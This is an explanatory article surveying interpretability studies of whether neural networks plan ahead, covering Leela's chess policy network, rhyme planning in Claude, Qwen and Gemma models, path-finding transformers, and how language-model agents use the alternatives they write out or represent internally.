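In some puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could complete the solution when given the first move.

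About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. The correct first move was usually a check, a capture or both, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced it with a quiet move, one that does neither.

The look-ahead mechanism was still active in most of these puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

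We can be less sure that look-ahead produced the correct move in every case. Among 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, Sandmann and colleagues removed the single connection in head 12 that Jenner and colleagues had identified. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other connections. Removing a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can take other routes through the network, so these are minimum estimates of how often the solution relied on look-ahead. Simple biases, such as a bias toward captures, could account for some of the rest.

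### One rook sacrifice

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook stands on g3, between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. The rook can take a piece on g7 with check, which opens the line between the queens. Black takes the rook, and White's queen captures Black's.

The table follows three of White's possible moves through the network.

| Policy read after | Rook takes on g7 | Queen takes on a7 | King steps to f1 |
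|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Final layer | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

The rook move was already ahead after layer 0, probably because early layers favor captures. The queen's capture on a7 also scored well at that layer, although it leaves the rook undefended. By layer 10, the network had separated the rook's good capture from the queen's bad one. The last few layers then moved most of the probability to the king move, which loses.

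The value head gives a very different result if the network runs again on the position after each move. It gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the rook capture and a 91.1% chance of losing after the king move.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player to move a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The average estimated chance of winning rose from 21.6% in the original position to 75.6% after the correct move. But comparing the two moves this way takes two extra runs of the network, one for each resulting position. The value head can recognise many of these wins once the first move has been played, but that doesn't mean the policy had access to the same estimate when it chose.

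### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe moves. To measure this, they used scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with handwritten rules for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its policy would change a feature on average:

average change = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and Δc(m) is how much that move changes the feature. Suppose an attacking move lowers the player's king safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 30. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average change is −10. If the probabilities shift to 0.3 and 0.7, the average becomes +15.

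Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the network's late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They put less weight on moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king.

The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. Using the same kind of ordinary positions, they calculated a direction in the activations that increased the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, and they subtracted it at every square after layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles they had kept out of the tuning. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

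The preference for safety is therefore an important cause of the wrong choices. But the steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Steering towards aggressive moves helps with puzzles in general because their solutions are often aggressive. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move was a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

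Sandmann and colleagues checked whether steering simply promoted these kinds of move. Features that better distinguished these moves tended to work better for steering, but the direction for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than expected from this relationship. A general preference for forcing moves probably explains only part of the improvement.

The preference usually helps. The final layer adds about 600 rating points. In nearly a quarter of the solved puzzles, another move ranked first after layer 13, and the final layer moved the correct one into first place. When the researchers ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target doesn't favor the wrong moves there. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in most games but fails in some unusual positions.

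Forgotten puzzles also appeared in other Leela networks of different sizes, but the steering and ablation experiments used only one network. The researchers have not identified exactly how the final layers implement the preference for safety.

### How close this comes to a decision tree

Leela's policy network looks ahead in the sense that information about later moves affects which move it picks now. The evidence is strongest for forced tactical lines. Even there, look-ahead competes with learned preferences about which kinds of move are good, so finding the look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict the network's move.

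The head carries information from the third move back to the first, which resembles backing up values in a decision tree, but researchers don't know what that information is. It could be an estimate of how good the position would be, or something simpler, such as a sign that the first move clears the way for an attack. Nobody has found a set of future positions inside the network, each with a value that the network passes back to the start.

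The evidence about the opponent's moves is also incomplete. A tree search for chess has to consider replies that would spoil a plan. Cruz could decode the opponent's future moves with a probe, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares the player moved to. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the replies in their puzzles were obvious. Positions with several good replies would better test whether the network compares them.

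If the value head scored a position by its best move, its average estimate for the forgotten puzzles would be at least 75.6%, the average chance of winning after the correct move. Its actual average estimate is 21.6%. This is much closer to the 23.0% that Sandmann and colleagues got by averaging the values after all legal moves, weighted by the probability that the network's policy gives each move. A good move therefore adds little to this average if the policy gives it a low probability.

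An external search can correct this by running the network on the positions that follow. Leela chose the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searched eight positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. Replacing the final policy with the one read after layer 13 raised the eight-position result to 75.3%. The final layer favored safer moves, so the search had spent longer on other moves before finding the right one.

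## Do language models choose future words before they write them?

Without search, Leela's policy network picks a move and then starts afresh on the next position. A language model also makes one choice per run. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, adds one token to the text and runs again. This procedure doesn't require the model to decide how a sentence will end before starting it. In a rhyming poem, though, the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it, and a writer who chooses that word last can easily get stuck.

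### Why a model might settle on a word early

Most language models are transformers, like Leela's network, but with a position for each token instead of each square. The model keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can copy information from them. It could therefore work out a rhyme at the end of one line, store it in the activations there, and use it throughout the next line.

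Training can encourage this, even though it usually scores a model only on how well it predicts each next token. The probability of the next word often depends on a word that comes later:

P(next word) = Σ P(later word) × P(next word | later word)

The sum is over all possible later words. Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose the noun is "accountant" 70% of the time and "bookkeeper" 30% of the time. The right probability for "an" is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A model that represents the likely noun can get this right, while one that has only learned that "a" is the more common article will usually get it wrong. But a model might also learn that "an" tends to follow sentences about financial records without representing "accountant" at all, and its output alone wouldn't show which method it used.

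Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing "latent planning" only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word or concept. For example, a representation of "accountant" has to make the model write "an" as well as "accountant".

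### Rabbits and habits

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the first causal evidence of this kind in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that translates a model's activations into many "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had at least two candidate rhymes available at once.

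The features also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?*. The line no longer included a comparison with an animal, which is what backward planning predicts.

In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), this changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned-word feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

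The two candidate rhymes, each with a different line leading to it, look a little like two branches of a decision tree. But the experiments don't show that the model internally generates both lines in full and scores them. It could simply choose the rhyme whose features are more active.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a similar result with a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" looks for activations that make the model more likely to write a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer's activations at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand samples of text to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

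scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of activations, "norm" rescales it, W holds the weights the model normally uses to turn its final-layer activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues adapted to read Leela's preferred move after each layer.

The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then swapped the activations' strengths along the "fight" and "light" directions. If "fight" had a strength of 5 and "light" a strength of 1, for example, the swap would make them 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. After the swap, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead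 of "coming fight".

The change to "morning" is important because an intervention that only made the model say "light" could have produced "coming light". This one also changed the preceding word to suit the new rhyme. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but only the last two words change in the paper's example.

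This couplet is one example, but the same kind of swap also worked on a larger set of questions that require an unstated intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative made the corresponding answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

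### "An" before "accountant"

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which range in size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

On sentences like the one about financial records, all five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

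A second task made it unlikely that smaller models fail because they don't know the noun. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to write "is" because the answer is 1. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but did not reliably use it to choose the verb, and still produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then looked for features that represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activations by five greatly improved models that had failed at it. The increase helped even the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have part of the planning mechanism. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right. Neither change to the features had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models probably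 get right by default.

The planning features for a noun such as "accountant" seem to influence the article indirectly, by activating features for saying "a" or "an". A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature directly increases the probability of "an" because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the intervention now hurt as often as it helped.

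### Qwen's couplets

Planning one word ahead is much easier than planning a line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They traced how it produced the rhymes and found a method that needed little planning. The start of the second line depended little on how the line would end. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

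The researchers also tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, where they suppressed the features for its sound and strengthened those for another. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. These models therefore planned ahead, at least in the sense that a representation in the first line affected a word at the end of the second.

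If the model were planning backward from the rhyme, steering it toward a new rhyme should also have made the words leading up to that rhyme suit it better. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from each original second line and its steered counterpart, then having the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both versions. Without steering, the model still completed the altered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the earlier words, but those changes did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

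In a small minority of couplets, the models had features that suggested planning over shorter distances. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

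Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of preparing for the later word. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the correct article before the model has to predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own output through reinforcement learning must continue from the wrong article, so this training may encourage planning more.

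### Planning in 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Google Gemma and Meta Llama families. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of 85 lines with the first rhyme, did the same for 85 lines with the second, and took the difference between the two averages. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

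One Gemma model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply a new one without seeing the first line. If the model had planned to end the line with "light", then "light" should still be a likely ending, even with no first line to rhyme with. All 23 models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. The researchers conclude that planning occurs in models with as few as 1 billion parameters,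 though it is weaker in small ones.

They also found the effect when models answered questions. Steering a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before it reached the noun. This happened in all 23 models, including sizes at which Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 never chose "an" correctly.

### Where the models keep the rhyme

A model that plans a rhyme at the line break should store information there that it later uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this information with probes and activation patching in more than ten models with up to 70 billion parameters.

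The probes were trained to predict the last word of the second line before the model wrote that word. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, did clearly better than one at the line's first word. If the model were only accumulating information as it wrote, the later probe would probably do at least as well, because it is closer to the rhyme.

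The researchers also patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme, one position at a time, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word of the first line worked well at every layer, but patching the line break had almost no effect. Although these models represent the coming rhyme at the line break, they hardly use that representation.

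Gemma-3-27B was the exception. In its early layers, only patching the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stopped working and patching the line break began to work, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33. The model had apparently copied the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. When Ma and Rui changed only the information these heads carried to the line break, the rhyme switched 57% of the time.

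Jacopin tested four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and couldn't find a plan at the line break in any of them. When Jacopin strengthened a feature for a rhyming word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the model started the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but the intervention had no effect on the rhyme at the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

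Jacopin had selected these features for the words they promote, so the experiment could have missed a plan represented in another way. In a second test that didn't rely on features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word that set the rhyme, and replaced all the activations at the line break in one poem with those from the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the Haiku result, not a refutation, because Haiku is a far larger model.

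### Why the verdicts differ

The studies intervened in different places and asked for different kinds of evidence.

| Study | Models | Place of intervention | Effect on the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | New rhyme, with suitable words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion parameters | End of first line | New rhyme in larger models, but little preparation for it |
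| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32 billion | Last word of first line, or line break | New rhyme, with some preparation for it |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Both places, separately | New rhyme from the last word; from the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four open models, up to 2.6 billion | Line break | New first word, same rhyme |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from where the studies intervened. Maar and colleagues could steer every model from the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's findings and Jacopin's failure to change the rhyme from the line break in small models.

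Changing the rhyme by editing activations at the last word of the first line is also weaker evidence of planning than changing it by editing them at the line break. Even a model that always improvises, and looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme, would change its rhyme if the activations for "wing" were made more like those for "night", just as it would if the word itself were replaced. The change would not show that the model had chosen "light" before it began the second line. The line break has no rhyming word to alter, so an effect there is better evidence that the model has already begun to work out the rhyme.

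The case for planning in small models therefore depends on the words before the rhyme, and the two main studies judged those words by different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. A line could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Similarly, a model whose use of "an" rises from 5% to 15% when steered has responded to the coming noun, but it still can't choose articles reliably.

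Steering with average activations may also change more than the rhyme. Lines that end in "night" and "light" are probably more often about darkness and the sky than lines that end in "brick" and "trick". If the steering vector encodes some of this subject matter, the model could write about the sky and then end on "light" because it fits, without having planned it. This is less of a concern for the swap from "fight" to "light", which changed the activations along only two directions, but that result comes from a single couplet.

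There is good evidence that Claude and at least one large Gemma model plan a whole line. For most open models, the evidence supports planning over a word or a short phrase. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but makes almost no use of the rhyme information at its line break.

Rhymes are also an unusually favourable case, because the preceding text indicates roughly where the rhyme must go and what it must sound like. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that information about future tokens fades quickly with distance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested written reasoning. Its probes ranked the correct token among their top five guesses more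 than half the time for the next two tokens, but predicted further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern.

### Do the unused alternatives survive?

An agent that compares options has to represent some that it doesn't take. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, by training small models to find paths through networks of numbered points. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. Each puzzle had two correct routes, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them.

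If a model wrote the first route, did its activations beforehand also contain information about the second? The researchers compressed the activations into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for each route, and measured the mutual information between the codes:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If two routes are equally likely, the mutual information between the route and the activations is 1 bit when the activations always identify the route, and 0 when they carry no information about it.

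For only the puzzles that the models solved, the researchers divided the information about the unused correct route by the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the model distinguished a route it could have taken from one that would have failed.

| Length of route | Training method | Ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
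| 6 points | Predict the next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | Predict several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore kept information about a correct answer they didn't write. The effect was much smaller for longer routes, where the models also solved fewer puzzles.

This shows that the alternatives are present, but not that they affect the choice. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so the information about the second route could be a by-product of checking which connections lead to the goal. The Haiku experiment gives stronger evidence of an effect, because suppressing "rabbit" led the model to use "habit". But neither study found a value attached to each alternative, which a tree search would need to choose between them.

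### Working back from the goal

The path-finding models also seemed to work partly backward. In the four-point puzzles, the activations before the first output contained more information about the third point on the route than about the second, even though the models had to write the second point first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think this is because the connections leave less doubt about the end of the route.

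In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues worked out how a small transformer could do this. They trained it to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal. Suppose the root is point 1, which leads to 3 and 4. Point 4 leads to 7 and 9, and point 9 leads to 12. A forward search for 12 has to choose between branches at 1 and again at 4. A backward search goes from 12 to 9, then to 4 and 1, without any choices, because each point has only one parent.

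The transformer learned to work backward, moving up the tree about one step per layer. Since it has a fixed number of layers, this alone would have limited it to short paths. It found longer paths by working out several pieces in parallel, at different token positions, and joining them. The method resembles how the Sokoban network builds paths backward from a target, though here the whole tree was in the prompt and the model didn't have to predict what any action would do.

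### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model can also compute intermediate steps that never appear in its output. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked token in the Jacobian lens was first 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49. In another test, a model had to choose A or B after being told that its previous choice had made it happy or sad. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping the activations for these two strategies reversed the choice.

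Writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to write. This harmed the model's school-level maths much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. With the directions removed, Sonnet 4.5, which wrote its sonnets without any written working, produced worse ones than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

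By late 2026, newer models were solving harder problems than their predecessors could without any written reasoning.

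## Do language-model agents act on the alternatives they consider?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When such a model plays a game, it often writes something like a decision tree, naming a move, predicting the reply, then dropping the move and trying another. Readers can see which options the model mentioned without decoding its activations. But a model can describe an alternative at length and then choose by some simpler rule, just as a network can hold information it doesn't use.

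### Turning written reasoning into a tree

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether language models act on the alternatives they consider, using a version of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four wins. The game is much less common online than chess, so models are less likely to rely on positions memorized in training.

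The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models in which each pair played four games. Full reasoning was available for only 14 of the models, counting GPT-OSS-120B twice because it played at two levels of reasoning effort. The developers of the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries. The 14 models produced 9,696 usable traces, each containing the reasoning for one turn.

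GPT-5 then converted every trace into a tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4), that the opponent might then reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could also play at (0,3). The tree has two branches from the current position, and the first splits in two. To check the conversion, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move.

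### Wide but shallow trees

A ply is one move by one player. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across models, which is less than a move and a reply. Individual models averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies. Earlier research estimated that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with experts looking further ahead.

These figures come from different kinds of measurement. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that nobody can observe a person's planning directly, so researchers usually infer it by fitting a computational model to the person's choices. The figure of 1.78 counts only moves that a language model wrote down. People's written notes might be equally shallow, and a language model might work out some replies without writing them down. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, computed intermediate sums that never appeared in its answer.

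Models with larger trees won more often. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, only breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025, versus p = 0.82 for depth). However, breadth and depth tended to rise together, and a comparison of 14 models could easily miss a modest benefit from depth.

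### Four rules for choosing a move

To find out how the models used their trees, the researchers compared four rules for predicting the chosen move. All four score a board the same way, adding points for the player's central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracting points for the opponent's.

Suppose a model considers moves *a* and *b*. The board after *a* looks worth 5, but the opponent's two possible replies lead to boards worth −2 and 1. The board after *b* looks worth only 3, but the replies lead to boards worth 2 and 4.

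| Rule | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: score the board right after the move | 5 | 3 | *a* |
| Full tree: apply minimax to every line in the trace | −2 | 2 | *b* |
| Discount: mix the two, giving the replies a weight *w* | 5 − 7*w* | 3 − *w* | *a* if *w* is below ⅓, *b* if it is above |
| No tree: score every legal move, mentioned or not | 5 | 3 | *a*, unless an unmentioned move scores higher |

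Each rule turns its values into probabilities:

P(move) = exp(value of move) / Σ exp(value of each candidate)

The myopic rule therefore assigns a probability of 88% to *a*, while the full-tree rule assigns 98% to *b*. The researchers fitted the scoring weights separately for each rule and each language model, then compared the predictions with the moves the model played.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the discount rule, the best-fitting *w* was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people, by contrast, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule did.

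The result partly depends on how the rules score a board. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 generic features instead of the ones designed for people. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full tree did, and *w* was zero for 10 of the 13 models. For the other three, it was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort). These few models may therefore give the replies some weight, and a weight of 0.44 would switch the choice from *a* to *b* in the example.

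The trees also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the first moves had no reply. The full-tree rule then has to compare a board before the opponent's reply with a board after it, which a sensible player wouldn't do. If a trace lists replies to *a* and none to *b*, the value of *a* drops to −2 while *b* stays at 3, even if *b* has an equally damaging reply that the model never wrote down.

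The poor fit is good evidence that the models don't apply minimax to the tree as written, but weaker evidence that they ignore what the opponent might do. Even the myopic rule counts the opponent's unblocked lines, and an unblocked line of three indicates what the opponent may do next. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues suggest that short-sighted choices could be sensible, because a model that often misjudges the board several moves ahead could play worse if it acted on those predictions. MuZero's learned world model was also less accurate over longer horizons.

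### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The fitted rules show a correlation between the tree and the move. To test for a causal effect, the researchers deleted parts of the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again based on the remaining text. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled each paragraph of the traces with the first move discussed and how far ahead the analysis went.

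| Edit to the trace | How often the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also remove everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Instead remove the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Remove the chosen move's discussion, then restore paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also restore paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

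The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, and the paragraphs about first moves account for nearly all of the effect. Restoring the opponent's replies as well made almost no difference.

However, a paragraph that mentions only a first move may contain a conclusion based on analysis of later moves. Suppose a model works through the replies to (2,4) and then writes that (2,4) looks strongest. Deleting the replies would still leave that conclusion in the text. A better test would change a predicted reply while the model is still reasoning and check whether its assessment of the first move changes.

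Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, in a grid where the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced a choice to see which move it preferred at each point. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which suggests that the alternatives did compete for a while. It typically settled about halfway through the trace, and the rest of the reasoning didn't change it.

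They also inserted a sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. The model thus often adopted a verdict that included no analysis of consequences, which fits the finding that deleting the deeper analysis makes little difference once a verdict has been stated.

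### Action values inside the network

A model might also evaluate its options before it writes anything. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such evaluations in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The first environment was a 5×5 grid in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells. The prompt records everything the agent has seen so far. The value of a move is minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal after it, treating unseen cells as free. For example, if the agent is at (1,1), the goal is at (1,4) and the only known obstacle is at (1,2), moving left or right leaves four steps, so each has a value of −4. Moving down leaves six, so its value is −6.

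The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent gets a request, such as a streaming media player for under $340, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the request. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by having the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards. They then compared pairs of products on the same page.

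Linear probes learned to predict which action had the higher value from activations recorded before the model began its answer. The table compares the probes' predictions with the models' choices.

| Environment and model | Model's choice right | Probe right | Probe right, choice wrong | Choice right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
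| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. It resembles the forgotten puzzles in chess, where Leela's network found a winning move and then overrode it. In the grid, the agents often went back and forth between the same cells. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 81% of its attempts, even when the map in its prompt pointed to a better route.

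### How much of the work does the probe do?

The probes had an advantage over the models because they were trained on the correct answers. The activations also contain the facts needed to work out those answers. In the two larger models, other probes classified each grid cell as free, blocked or unseen with 96% to 98% accuracy. A linear probe could learn to add such facts together, subtracting a lot from the score for "up" when the cell above is blocked and adding a little when the goal is higher on the board. This sum would often rank the moves correctly even if the network never combined the facts itself.

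Luo and colleagues partly address this by comparing the probe with Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe still ranked the moves well when the agent needed a detour, so it had learned more than the direction of the goal. But the probe was trained on the correct answers, while Manhattan distance is a fixed formula. A stricter comparison would train the same kind of probe on the map itself, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board.

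In the shop, simple word overlap between the request and the product was already a strong predictor, so the probe may have picked up on similar clues. The researchers also counted one product as better whenever its average reward was higher, however small the difference, so some of the "wrong" choices may have reduced the agent's reward only slightly.

### Natural Value Transport

If the activations contain a value that the model doesn't use, changing the activations might make the model use it. Pushing them along the probe's direction, the most obvious change to try, had small and inconsistent effects.

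A simplified example shows why a good probe can give a poor direction for steering. Suppose one activation is the sum of the value *v* and some unrelated quantity *n*, and a second activation is *n* alone:

h₁ = v + n

h₂ = n

The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals *v* exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But when *v* rises by 1 and *n* stays the same, only h₁ changes, so the natural direction is (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also lowers h₂, which the network may need for something else.

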